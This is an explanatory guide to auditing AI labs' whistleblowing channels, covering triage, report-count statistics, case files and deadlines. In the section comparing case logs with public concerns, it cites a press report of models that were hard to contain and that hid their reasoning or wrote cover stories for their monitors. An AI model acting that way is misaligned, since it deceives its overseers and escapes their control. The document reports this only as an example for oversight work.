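Even a posted letter leaves traces of its sender. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, fined Barclays chief executive James Staley after he tried to identify the writer of an anonymous letter. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) gives a day-by-day account of the events.

In June 2016, a Barclays director received a letter from someone claiming to represent a long-standing shareholder. The writer criticised the hiring of an employee and questioned how Staley had handled concerns about that person at a previous employer. Compliance opened a whistleblowing case. Three days later, a similar letter reached the bank's New York office from people who described themselves as Barclays employees.

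Staley believed that outsiders had written both letters out of malice. On June 28 he asked the bank's security team to identify the author of the shareholder letter. The next day senior colleagues, including the head of compliance and the general counsel, advised him not to. He accepted their advice, and the whistleblowing team told security to stop.

On July 8, Compliance told Staley that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated and that it would not try to identify the author. The FCA found that he mistakenly took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. Three days later he told the security team that he had clearance. Through contacts in the United States, the team learned when and where someone had bought the postage and how much it cost. It tried but failed to get video of the purchase, and it never identified the author.

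The FCA fined Staley £321,200 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, fined him a further £321,230 (*Final Notice*, 2018). Both fines included a 30% discount for settling early.

Barclays already had a suitable policy, which allowed the bank to identify an anonymous whistleblower only if the whistleblowing team had found the allegations false and malicious. Staley had heard the advice less than two weeks before he gave the second order, so more training would probably not have stopped him. The bank lacked a check on the people who carried out the order. If the security team had needed written approval from the head of the whistleblowing team before tracing anyone, it would have had to ask on July 11, and the head would have refused. The chair of the audit committee should receive a copy of any such approval,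 and no one a report is about should be able to request or approve a trace.

Compliance could also have avoided the misunderstanding. It briefed Staley by phone on a complaint that was partly about him, and recorded afterwards that there were no follow-up issues. A short written statement that the case was still open and that nobody was allowed to try to identify the author would have been much harder to misread.

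An auditor who reads only the whistleblowing files could miss a case like this, because the search took place in another department. She should start with the security team's records, list every attempt that year to identify the author of an anonymous message, and look for a matching approval. According to the Bank of England, of which the PRA is part, Barclays had to report to the regulators every year until the end of 2020 on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The senior people who oversaw its whistleblowing arrangements also had to vouch personally for those arrangements. A lab's audit committee could ask for the same report without waiting for a regulator.

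### Contractors, former staff and outside evaluators

One reason Staley did not see the shareholder letter as whistleblowing was that the bank's policy covered only employees. But the whistleblowing team treated internal and external reports alike, partly because it could rarely tell where an anonymous one came from. The FCA notes that new rules from September 2016 required firms to protect "any person" who raises a concern. A lab should treat all anonymous reports alike, whether they seem to come from staff or outsiders, because it has to decide whether to protect the writer before it knows who they are.

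Contractors may not be able to open the intranet page that lists the channel, so the auditor should look for it from a contractor's account. OpenAI relies on the employers of its outside staff to pass on most misconduct concerns "as appropriate". The auditor could ask the main staffing agencies how many concerns they received in the past year and how many they passed on. If no agency knows who at the lab should receive a concern, the route does not work in practice.

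Former employees lose their laptops and intranet access on their last day. The auditor can test whether they can still reach the channel by using only the company's public website. She should also check that the mailbox for an open case still works after the reporter leaves, since a reporter who resigns during an investigation may have the most to report.

Outside evaluators who work inside a lab may find it hard to report anonymously. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two such visits in 2026. One person from METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's chief executive has since promised evaluators desks and company laptops. The proposed security terms for such visits include activity logging and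 anomaly detection, which are reasonable precautions but make the laptops a poor choice for sending anonymous reports. If only one evaluator is in the building, an anonymous report that reads as if an outsider wrote it also identifies its author.

Evaluators therefore depend more on their contracts than on anonymity. *Embedded Assessments* recommends that the agreement preserve any whistleblowing rights they have, and notes that METR's public account of the Anthropic visit describes no formal process for escalating a finding the company declined to fix. AIWI thinks Anthropic's reporting policy seems to cover research partners and evaluation organisations, but was still trying to establish the exact scope when it published its first assessment. The auditor can check what protections and reporting routes evaluators have at her own company by reading each evaluator's contract and asking the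 evaluators who they would call.

Evaluators may also hear concerns from staff, including some not raised with management. The agreement should specify whether an evaluator may pass these on without naming the source. Otherwise, she may have to choose between keeping to her confidentiality terms and passing on a warning that nobody else has received.

### Reports that leave out the evidence

A lab whose hotline runs on an outside vendor's system has a good reason to tell staff to leave out technical details, because a description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker who broke into the vendor. But those details are often the evidence. If an engineer can't name the model, the test or the dates, "we cannot say what the model did for two weeks" becomes "a monitoring problem", and the people triaging the report have nothing to judge.

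Staff may leave details out of a report even without a rule telling them to. OpenAI lists mishandling restricted data as misconduct, along with taking company documents outside its IT system "unless protected by law". An employee who wants to attach a log file to an Integrity Line report has to decide whether the law protects her, probably without a lawyer.

It is better for the engineer to file a short report on the vendor's system that tells Compliance where to find the evidence, such as a test number and a range of dates. Compliance then retrieves the records itself. It should do so quickly, because companies delete old logs on a schedule, and it should request more records than it needs so that the request doesn't point to the reporter. The engineer shouldn't reopen the files just before she reports, since that may leave a new log entry under her name. For longer explanations, the company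 could provide an encrypted upload page on its own systems that doesn't require a login, with uploads that only Compliance can read.

The auditor can test whether a rule about technical details does harm by taking some old reports, removing everything the rule forbids, and giving them to a specialist who hasn't seen the cases. If the specialist would have closed a report that turned out to be serious, the rule is too strict.

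### Asking staff what they know

A survey is the obvious way to find out whether staff know of a hotline and feel comfortable using it, which US prosecutors ask about. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors consider how good a compliance programme was both at the time of the offence and when they decide on charges. A survey that a company runs only after a scandal comes too late to help with the first assessment.

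"Are you aware of the Integrity Line?" is a poor question, because it supplies the answer and most people would rather say yes. A better survey starts with an open question before it mentions any channel: "If you thought your team was ignoring a safety problem with a model, where could you take it?" The next questions can test what people believe about the channel, with "don't know" as an option:

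- Can you use it without giving your name?
- Can the company tell if you report from a work laptop?
- Would you use it if the concern was about your director?

The auditor already knows the correct answer to the laptop question from the network tests. If most staff wrongly believe that a work laptop is safe, the company has to correct them before someone uses one to report. Staff who wrongly believe that no route is safe probably won't report at all.

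If the survey has to list channels by name, it can include one that doesn't exist. Suppose 70% of staff say they know the real channel and 20% say they know the invented one. If people who don't know the real channel also claim to know it 20% of the time, the share who actually know it is (70 − 20) / (100 − 20), or about 63%.

People who distrust the channel may also distrust the survey, so the auditor should not assume that those who didn't answer resemble those who did. If 60% of staff respond and 80% of respondents can name the channel, between 48% and 88% of all staff can name it. An outside firm should collect the answers and withhold results for any group so small that its results could identify someone. The firm should report contractors and recent hires separately where their numbers allow, because the company-wide average can be high even when a team of testers has never heard of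 the channel.

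## What the number of reports does and does not show

Unlike a survey of what staff think they would do with a concern, the case log records what some of them did. Boards often see the log as one number, the reports received that year. Unlike a low accident rate, a low count can be a good or a bad sign, because it depends on how many concerns arise, how many the ordinary route settles, and how many people are willing to report the rest.

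A rising count can be good news. If a lab stops requiring a company login for its reporting form and reports go from 20 to 35 a year, the most likely reason is that more people can now use the form. The accounting professor Kyle Welch says in Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch* (2019) that the easiest way to reduce the number of reports is to hide the hotline's phone number. A board that praises managers for a low count gives them a reason to do that.

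Sometimes a rise in reports does mean that things have got worse, and the dates in the case log can help an auditor tell. If most of the extra reports describe events from before the form moved, staff are probably raising concerns they had kept to themselves. If they describe recent events in one team, the auditor should look at that team.

### Stubben and Welch's study

Welch and Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah tested whether companies with more internal reports do worse. Their study, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Journal of Accounting Research, 2020), used data from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and case management software. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* describes the data as nearly two million reports at 1,000 public companies. Welch's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline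 Reporting* (2020) dates the reports to between 2004 and 2017 but gives the number of companies as roughly 5,000. The researchers did not see names or the text of any report.

They measured how actively each company used its system in three ways, one of which was the number of reports from employees. They then compared use with later lawsuits, settlements and government fines. The two professors gave results from an earlier version in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). An increase in use of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) went with these differences:

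| Period | Pending material lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

More internal reports were also associated with fewer and smaller government fines. The 2018 version found no evidence that active systems increased outside reports, and Welch later described a decrease in reports to the federal workplace safety agency.

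These are correlations, and the researchers could not assign hotlines to companies at random. One possible confounder, the amount of misconduct, can't explain why companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits, because serious misconduct should produce more of both.

A more troublesome possibility is that well-run companies both promote their hotlines and stay out of court. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* quotes Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with rapid growth, weaker governance or weaker internal controls were less likely to use their reporting systems actively. Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* says that larger and more profitable firms can spend more on governance. Stubben and Welch controlled for factors such as industry and year, but company accounts don't show how willing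 managers are to listen. Lawsuits could also reduce reporting, if lawyers for a company already being sued want staff to put less in writing. Welch told Constantine Cannon that he hoped differences between countries' laws would provide something closer to an experiment.

AI labs have grown quickly, and the study would lead an auditor to expect few reports at a fast-growing company, so a low count at a lab is no sign of health. The study's outcomes also fit labs poorly, since a near miss with a model usually leads to no lawsuit or fine. The study gives a board good reason not to treat a high count as proof of a badly run company, but it doesn't show that collecting more reports would make a lab safer.

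### The benchmarks

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025.

| Measure | Median organisation, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65, the highest so far |
| Anonymous reports | 55% |
| Reports that proved at least partly correct (the substantiation rate) | 44% |
| Days to close a case | 28, up from 21 in 2024 |

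NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it benefits if companies believe that more reports are better. Its data also leave out any organisation that received fewer than ten reports in the year, which inflates the rate for small companies. A lab with 200 staff, for example, would need at least 5 reports per 100 employees to be counted.

Even among the organisations included, the middle half ranged from 0.71 to 4.36 reports per 100 employees. The rate depends heavily on what a company logs. The median was 1.06 for organisations that record only hotline and web reports, and 2.36 for those that also record concerns from emails, letters and conversations. A lab that compares its hotline rate with the overall median of 1.65 may seem to have few reports only because it leaves out reports that others include.

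A high substantiation rate, which NAVEX treats as a good sign, could also mean that staff report only what they can prove, but a channel meant to catch near misses needs people to report suspicions. The measure doesn't suit OpenAI's safety reviews either, since they can end without anyone being proved right or wrong.

Closing times can mislead too. NAVEX warns that some cases closed on the day they arrive have only moved to another department, which is still working on them. In the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters ever logged back in to follow up, so even if a lab posts every monthly update that California requires, most of its anonymous reporters may never read one.

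People still find many problems that controls miss. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analysed 2,402 frauds that its members, professional fraud examiners, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, compared with 15% for internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips. Those who reported to a person instead of through a formal mechanism most often chose their direct supervisor, so a hotline count leaves out many of the warnings a company receives.

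These figures cover only frauds that someone discovered, and nobody knows what would have exposed the others. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting mechanism and 17 months at those without one, but organisations that set one up probably have better controls in general. An AI lab can also scan its models' activity automatically, which a company can't do with its staff's intentions, so tips may account for a smaller share of what the lab finds.

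### How many safety reports to expect

An auditor can use a benchmark to judge whether an empty log is surprising. Suppose a lab has 4,000 staff and receives 1.5 reports per 100 employees a year, a little under NAVEX's median. It should expect 60 reports a year, and if 5% of them concern AI safety, 3 of the 60 should be about that.

If safety reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate of three a year, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of receiving none is e^-3, or about 5%, where e is about 2.718 and the exponent is minus the expected number. A year without any safety reports would then deserve an explanation.

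However, the 5% share is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows the result for other shares, and for a lab at NAVEX's 25th percentile, with 0.71 reports per 100 employees.

| Share of reports about AI safety | Expected a year, at 1.5 per 100 | Chance of none | Chance of none at 0.71 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 55% | 75% |
| 2% | 1.2 | 30% | 57% |
| 5% | 3 | 5% | 24% |
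| 10% | 6 | 0.2% | 6% |

If the share is 1%, a year with no reports is more likely than not, and the lab would need five such years in a row to have evidence as strong as a single year with no reports would give if the share were 5%.

No public benchmark appears to exist for the share of reports that concern AI safety. NAVEX sorts reports into 24 types of risk, and AI safety isn't one of them. The closest is probably product quality and safety, with 0.69% of reports, but that covers any company's products, and NAVEX's largest customer groups are in retail and health care. A report about a dangerous model might equally be filed under "other" or under the catch-all business integrity type, which accounts for 23% of all reports. The labs could supply the figure, but AIWI found that none of the major AI companies publishes metrics on how well its channel works.

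The 5% is the chance that a working channel would have an empty log. The chance that a channel with an empty log works also depends on how likely the auditor thought it was to work beforehand. Suppose the auditor thought the channel was 80% likely to work, and that a broken channel would certainly receive no reports. After an empty year, the probability that it works falls to (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1), or about 17%. With a share of 1%, it falls only to about 69%. An auditor who had already found a dead link or a login page would start lower than 80%.

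Reports about AI safety probably don't arrive independently either. A disputed launch might produce five in a week, followed by none for a year. Bunching makes years with no reports more common than the formula predicts, so the percentages in the table are probably too low.

The auditor can replace the guess with evidence from her own company by adding a question to the anonymous staff survey: "In the past year, did you have a safety concern that your team did not resolve?" If 40 of the 4,000 staff answer yes and the log contains 3 safety reports, at most about one in 13 of those people used the channel. The figure is rough, because some people will misremember and several may share one concern, but it doesn't depend on what happens at retail chains. Before counting, she should read all 60 reports herself, since a safety concern may be logged as something else.

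### Comparing the log with concerns known from outside

Nuclear regulators have long checked internal channels against reports made outside them. Workers at American nuclear plants can report safety concerns to their employer or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which calls the reports it receives allegations. Thompson (1997) reasoned in *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations* that if a plant's owner receives few concerns and the NRC receives many allegations, staff may regard the internal process as ineffective or feel unable to speak up. Many internal concerns and few allegations may suggest the reverse.

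Thompson, then the NRC's acting executive director, also warned against relying on raw counts. The number of workers on site, fears about job security and familiarity with the NRC's process can all affect them. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, allegations rose from 13 to 37 in a year while the owner was cutting jobs. But the plant's new internal programme had received 223 concerns in under two years, so it is hard to draw conclusions from these figures.

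At the St. Lucie plant in Florida, allegations nearly tripled in a year, to 44. NRC inspectors judged the plant's internal programme effective overall but noted that staff lacked confidence in how it protected their identities. Years later, NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 again highlighted St. Lucie for its volume of allegations. The agency also confirmed that operations staff felt discouraged from raising concerns.

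No regulator publishes comparable counts for AI labs, but concerns sometimes become public when people explain why they left, staff sign open letters, or insiders talk to journalists. An auditor can collect these concerns and look for them in the case log. For example, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on November 24, 2026, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be safely released. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

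OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow more security work.

The auditor first turns the article into a list of concerns specific enough to search for. "Models are too powerful" is too vague, but Mills's sources also described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and models that hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An engineer could have reported either problem. Someone who hasn't seen the case log should write the list, so that nobody words a concern to fit a report already on file.

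The auditor then searches the reports from the year before publication, because a later report may only repeat the news. She reads the text of each report rather than relying on its category, and includes cases that went to human resources or security. She also searches records from the ordinary route, such as incident files and the minutes of the safety committee.

| Where the concern appears | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
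|---|---|---|
| Case log | The channel received the concern | Whether anyone acted, and why someone still went to a reporter |
| Safety committee's papers but not the case log | Staff raised it through the ordinary route | Whether the committee heard the substance, and whether staff could have used the channel if it had not |
| Neither | A reporter may know something the company has no record of | Whether the concern came from this company, and why nobody reported it |

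The absence of a concern from the case log proves little on its own. According to Mills, people inside both companies were already debating whether to release future models. Staff who can argue openly with those in charge don't need a hotline. Mills also doesn't say how many sources came from each company, and some of those she describes were outside both. A lab might have no record of a fear because the other lab's staff held it.

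If a concern appears in neither place, the auditor has a stronger reason to worry, especially when the concern is specific and the company later confirms it. Even then, the records won't show why nobody used the channel. A lack of public concerns doesn't show that the channel works either, because people who are too frightened to use a hotline may also be too frightened to talk to a journalist.

This search could easily turn into a hunt for the source. The auditor should search for topics, never for people, and should not examine access records or messages. It is safest to do the comparison once a year for everything made public in that time. If she opens the case log the morning after an embarrassing article, staff will reasonably assume that the company is looking for whoever talked. In her report to management, she should describe the concerns and say whether the company had a record of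 them, without quoting any case.

The comparison can also help her interpret an empty log. A lab might explain a year without safety reports by saying that such concerns are rare, as in the top row of the table of expected reports. That explanation is hard to believe if a dozen of its own people have described serious fears to a journalist and the safety committee's papers don't mention them.

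## Testing triage and investigation

An entry in the case log shows only that the lab received a concern. Compliance staff must then take the concern through eight steps, each of which leaves evidence an auditor can request.

| Step | Evidence to ask for | Typical defect |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The hotline vendor's own list of reports, matched one by one to case numbers | A concern sent by email gets an answer but no case number |
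| Classification | The original text next to the category and urgency that triage staff chose, with their reason | Missing test records become an "IT issue" |
| Conflict check | A dated note, made before assignment, of the people and decisions the report criticises | Staff check whether the investigator is accused but not whether he approved the decision |
| Assignment | The investigator's technical background and reporting line | The case goes to whoever is free |
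| Fact-finding | The logs and messages collected, interview notes, and a list of what the investigator could not get | The investigator interviews the team and never opens the test records |
| Conclusion | Draft and final findings, with the evidence for each | The finding answers a narrower question than the reporter asked |
| Closure | Proof that someone carried out each follow-up action | The case closes when a manager promises a fix |
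| Reply | Every message to the reporter, with its date | "We have completed our review" |

The auditor should test logging first, because she will draw the cases for her other tests from the log. The NRC also runs a channel through which its own staff can formally challenge its technical positions, and these disputes resemble safety concerns at an AI lab. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) covers five years of the channel's files. Only three of the seven offices examined counted the disagreements their staff filed, and one could not account for any of its files from before 1998. The auditors concluded that the agency had no accurate list of its formal cases. A lab's auditor should therefore build her own list from the vendor's records, the compliance mailbox and any letters, then look for each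 item in the case management system.

Classification often fails because staff disagree about what the channel is for. In 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gained an office to handle whistleblower reports. The department's inspector general described the office's problems in *Failures Implementing Aspects of the VA Accountability and Whistleblower Protection Act* (2019). According to Federal News Network, the office declined complaints within its scope because staff were confused about its mission, and the inspector general wanted clear written guidance on triage. Before reviewing any case files, an auditor can ask three triage staff separately what counts as a safety concern. Three different answers would reveal a defect in triage.

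The conclusion needs a separate check because people other than the investigator may influence it. In misconduct cases, OpenAI's investigators share their findings with HR or similar partners, then agree on the outcome and any discipline with a manager. Managers have to decide on discipline, but they shouldn't be able to change the factual findings. The auditor can compare the findings from before and after the discussion with the manager and ask why any of them changed.

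OpenAI also warns that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague. That is fair, but the auditor should check that Compliance asked the reporter questions through the Integrity Line before deciding the report was too vague to investigate.

### Re-performing triage

Files can show whether triage staff wrote down a reason, but not whether it was a good one. To find out, the auditor can use re-performance, in which a second qualified person does the same task without knowing the first result.

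Suppose a lab received 60 reports last year and triage staff classed three as AI safety concerns. The auditor gives a reviewer the original text of all 60, without the category, the handler's name or the outcome. The reviewer should see only what triage staff had at the time, because someone who knows that a report later delayed a launch is more likely to call it urgent. The reviewer sorts the reports, and the auditor compares the results with the triage staff's categories.

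| | Reviewer: safety | Reviewer: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: safety | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Triage: other | 4 | 53 | 57 |
| Total | 7 | 53 | 60 |

Triage staff and the reviewer agree on 56 of the 60 reports, or 93%. But most reports are plainly not about safety, so two people who sorted them at random in the same proportions would still agree on about 84.5%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.933 − 0.845) / (1 − 0.845), or about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The board may find it more useful to know that triage staff recognised three of the seven reports that the reviewer considered safety concerns.

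The reviewer may be wrong about some of the other four, so a third person should read them without knowing who chose what. If that person agrees with the reviewer on three, triage staff missed three of six real safety concerns. All the errors are in the same direction, which suggests a common cause, such as a form with no category for models. The auditor should re-perform the urgency rating in the same way.

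A company can also have a second person review triage decisions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed a committee that handles complaints about federal inspectors general and their senior staff. GAO reports that the committee received 16,245 complaints from fiscal year 2021 to the middle of fiscal year 2025, and that these led to 460 cases for review and 15 investigation reports. Many of the rest were probably outside the committee's remit, but an auditor who sampled only from the 460 would miss any complaint that intake staff had wrongly turned away. The committee's policy calls for a second review of complaints that seem frivolous, and GAO recommended that the committee follow it. A lab with 60 reports a year could easily have a second person read every report that triage staff propose to reject or send to another department.

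### Why safety concerns are harder to judge than fraud

An investigator looking into a false expense claim has a rule, a receipt and an amount of money, so two competent investigators will usually reach the same answer.

A safety concern may not involve a broken rule. For example, an employee might think Anthropic should pause development even though its scaling policy doesn't require it. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it is free to pause, but an investigator looking for a violation would still close the employee's case.

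The evidence is also technical, and it can disappear. To check a claim that testers understated a model's abilities, an investigator may need to repeat the test on the same version of the model with the same settings. If the team has since deleted that version, the investigator has only the team's account. The auditor should check how soon after each report someone ordered the relevant models and logs to be kept.

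Experts who have all the evidence may still disagree, for example about whether a test score shows a real danger or the test was badly designed. So if an outside specialist re-performs the investigation and disagrees with the company, the company may have got it wrong, or the question may just be hard. To tell which, the auditor can use two outside specialists who work independently. If they disagree with each other as often as with the company, their disagreement with the company is weak evidence of a defect. The auditor should then ask whether the investigator considered the strongest evidence on each side and explained his choice.

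### Reviewing a decision or investigating misconduct

OpenAI chose to review the decision behind a safety concern instead of investigating the people who made that decision, which avoids a misleading result. An investigation usually finds an allegation either substantiated or unsubstantiated. "We should have tested this model for longer" would nearly always be found unsubstantiated, and the reporter and the board could both take that to mean the testing was adequate.

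William Travers, the NRC's executive director, made a similar argument in management's reply to the 2000 audit, writing that the process was "about disclosure, not about consensus". He thought its success depended on accurate, complete and timely disclosure, not on whether the people who filed were satisfied. He also asked the auditors to replace "resolve" with "dispose", since some staff took a resolved case to mean that their view had been accepted.

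The danger is that a review ends without a formal finding, leaving no finding to record or count. OpenAI's Compliance team tracks each concern, so the record should at least show that it was raised. But a review can conclude that the concern is about a decision that "has been or is being made with appropriate stakeholder involvement", and Compliance could reach that outcome whether the reporter was right or wrong. If ten reviews ended this way, a board that counts substantiated cases would count none, even if all ten reporters had described the same weakness.

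California's SB 53 requires monthly updates on the status of the developer's "investigation of the disclosure" and the actions taken in response, according to the text on FindLaw. The auditor should count every open review as a case that needs these updates, though a company might argue that a review is not an investigation. That argument seems poor, since the Legislature also required updates on actions and did not specify how formal an investigation must be.

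A review can be informal in tone and still leave a full record. Under the directive that NRC (2023) issued for its staff channel, each accepted case gets a control number and a panel, normally of three people, one of them from a list that the employee can propose. The panel writes a short summary of the issues and sends it to the employee for comment and agreement. It must ignore her qualifications and possible motives. Its report must be detailed enough for an independent reader to understand the basis for its conclusions. A senior manager can reject the panel's advice but must give the employee a decision with reasons, which she can appeal.

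The agreed summary is the most useful part for a lab to copy. It lets the reporter object if, for example, a draft reduces "we cannot say what the model did for two weeks" to "logging issue". The NRC does not accept anonymous submissions to this process, but a manager can submit on behalf of an employee who wants her name kept confidential. A lab could use the hotline's mailbox to agree on the summary with an anonymous reporter.

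The record of a review should name the decision under challenge, the people who made it and the information they had. It should also include any expert advice that went against the outcome. If Compliance then chooses from a short list of outcomes, the company can count them:

- The decision-makers already had the information.
- They received new information and kept their decision.
- They received new information and changed it.
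- The facts are in dispute, so an investigator will establish them.

The last outcome prevents a company from using a review to avoid an investigation. If someone may have misled the decision-makers or destroyed records, the case is no longer a disagreement about judgement. The auditor should look for a written rule on when a review must become an investigation, and read every review that might have met its conditions.

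The NRC's process was thorough but slow. It aimed to finish a case within 135 business days, about six months, which is long enough for an AI lab to release the disputed model and its successor. In October 2025, Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended that the agency scale its response to each case's safety significance and create ways to settle cases without escalation. The agency has since set a target of 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). A screening tool now ranks the issue's importance at the start, and staff handling a case work on nothing else until they finish.

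The agency sees ten or fewer formal disagreements a year, so the scale of its new process suits a lab. It has little evidence so far that the process works. Two pilot cases took an average of 7.5 business days, but both concerned draft documents, not the established positions that used to take longest. Screening also makes the first judgement more important, because an issue that staff wrongly rank as minor gets only a brief review. A lab that copies the tool should therefore re-perform the rankings to check them.

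### Concerns raised informally

Most disagreements never become a case. The NRC recommends informal discussion as the routine way to settle them, and does not require a time limit, tracking or a written record. OpenAI and Anthropic also encourage such conversations. They are useful because people speak more freely when nobody opens a case, and a colleague can often clear up a misunderstanding quickly.

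If four engineers separately mention the same gap in monitoring to four managers, each manager may treat it as a small matter, and nobody will know that four engineers raised it. If the gap later causes an incident, the company may honestly believe that nobody warned it.

The NRC has a partial remedy called rapid resolution. Before a formal case begins, the programme's manager can bring the employee and the decision-maker together to try to settle the matter within ten business days. If they agree, the responsible managers email her the resolution, with a copy to the programme, and she withdraws her submission. This leaves a record, but she may withdraw because she feels outnumbered at the meeting. An auditor should read the emails for all withdrawn cases. The auditor should also find out whether the employees thought the matter was settled, where the programme can ask them without exposing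 anyone.

A lab could log the date, topic and answer for each informal question without recording who asked it. That would be enough to reveal the four engineers' shared concern. Whoever answers should open a case if the answer is "possibly a breach", or if the same topic comes up again after the company said it had dealt with the issue.

OpenAI expects its managers to escalate issues promptly. An auditor can test this by asking perhaps ten managers to describe the last safety concern someone brought to them and what they did about it, then checking for a record in meeting notes, incident files or the case log. Managers tend to remember the concerns they handled well, so this test probably understates how often they fail to escalate.

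### How many files to read

Suppose an auditor randomly samples 30 closed files and finds no defects. If the true defect rate is p, the chance of 30 clean files is (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit, the highest defect rate still reasonably consistent with the sample. For a sample of n clean files, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

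| Clean files in the sample | Quick estimate, 3/n | Exact 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

If an auditor finds no defects in 30 files, the defect rate could still be about 10%. The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of a much larger set of files. If the lab has only 60 files, the auditor has read half of them, and the upper limit on the defect rate falls to about 7%, or four defective files.

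Sampling works for channels with many cases. GAO tested whether the Justice Department's inspector general notified people on time by examining a sample of FBI whistleblowers' retaliation complaints large enough to generalise from. In its review of the inspectors general committee, it also used a generalisable sample for opened cases, but it chose which completed investigations to examine by judgement.

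A lab's auditor should read all the safety files, because there are so few and one lost warning could matter more than 50 late replies about expenses. If there are six files and all are in order, she knows, without sampling error, that the lab handled this year's cases properly. She can't promise the same for next year, since a process that fails more than a third of the time could still produce six clean files. Combining several years gives a tighter limit on the failure rate, but only if the process and the staff have stayed much the same.

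The auditor should also read every report about a senior executive, every case that closed on the day it arrived, and every case that triage staff sent to another department. She can sample the ordinary misconduct files. If she finds a defect, its cause matters more than how often it appears in the sample. A typing error in one file may never recur, but a category missing from the intake form will misdirect every report that belongs in it.

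### When the investigator owns the policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer investigates alleged breaches of the scaling policy unless a case goes to one of the alternative recipients. The auditor needs to know who decides that the officer shouldn't handle a case, and whether they decide before the officer reads the report. If the officer decides, the check depends on him noticing his own bias.

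The NRC's inspector general heard of two cases in which this kind of conflict may have affected the answer. In one, a former employee said that a panel member had to check his own calculations. In the other, a panel of staff who reported to a director rejected a view that the director opposed. The employee took the matter further, and a new panel whose members did not report to that director reversed the decision. The reversal doesn't prove that the first panel was biased, because second panels sometimes see things differently, but it shows why an auditor should check panel members' reporting lines as well as their names.

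Conflicts can also arise after a case is first assigned properly. Between June 2017 and May 2018, the VA's whistleblower office referred 2,526 submissions to other parts of the department, according to U.S. Medicine. Officials recalled regional managers who passed referrals to the facility that the whistleblower wanted investigated. GAO had found that the department's procedures allowed this. An auditor should therefore trace each case through to the last person who worked on it.

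For each safety case, the auditor can list everyone who made, approved or advised on the disputed decision, then list everyone who triaged, investigated or advised on the report, including the technical experts. Anyone on both lists has a potential conflict of interest, as does any investigator who reports to someone on the first list. AIWI points out that OpenAI does not specify whether its subject experts come from inside or outside the company, so the experts deserve particular attention there.

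The policy's owner can still explain in writing what the policy means and why he made the decision, while someone else decides whether that decision was sound. At a small lab, that person may have to come from outside. If the default investigator hasn't handed over a case in three years, the auditor should check whether any of the cases he kept concerned his own decisions.

### Deadlines and replies

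The auditor can calculate most timeliness results from dates alone. She should start the clock when the vendor received the report, because otherwise a case opened a week late will look on time. She then compares the dates of the acknowledgement, each update and the closure with the company's targets and legal requirements. She should separate safety concerns from misconduct, since a company may have set deadlines only for misconduct reports, as OpenAI has.

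An average of closed cases can hide the worst delays. The NRC's formal disagreements took about 200 days on average over five years, but that figure left out one case that had been open for six years and another that had taken five. Including both raised the average to more than 900 days, which implies that the original average covered only about three cases. The auditor should list every open case by age beside the average, and with so few cases she can give all the dates.

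She should also look for an explanation of each delay. At the NRC's headquarters offices, only 11% of panel reports in the informal first stage met the 30-day deadline, and 81% of the files contained no explanation for the lateness. One director told an employee his decision seven months after receiving the panel's recommendations. Only five of the 27 employees interviewed said anyone had notified them of delays. Yet 12 of the 27 considered the process timely and eight did not, so surveying reporters can't replace checking the dates.

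Staff under pressure to meet a deadline may close a case on day 29 and open a new one for the remaining work. The auditor can find these by listing cases that closed shortly before a deadline and searching for later cases on the same subject.

The auditor also needs to check the content of monthly updates, because software can send "your report remains under review" every month without telling the reporter what the company has done. The auditor can give the original report and all the replies to someone who hasn't seen the file, and ask them what the company concluded and what it changed. If that person can't answer, the reporter probably couldn't either. The auditor then compares the replies with the file, since a clear reply can still be false.

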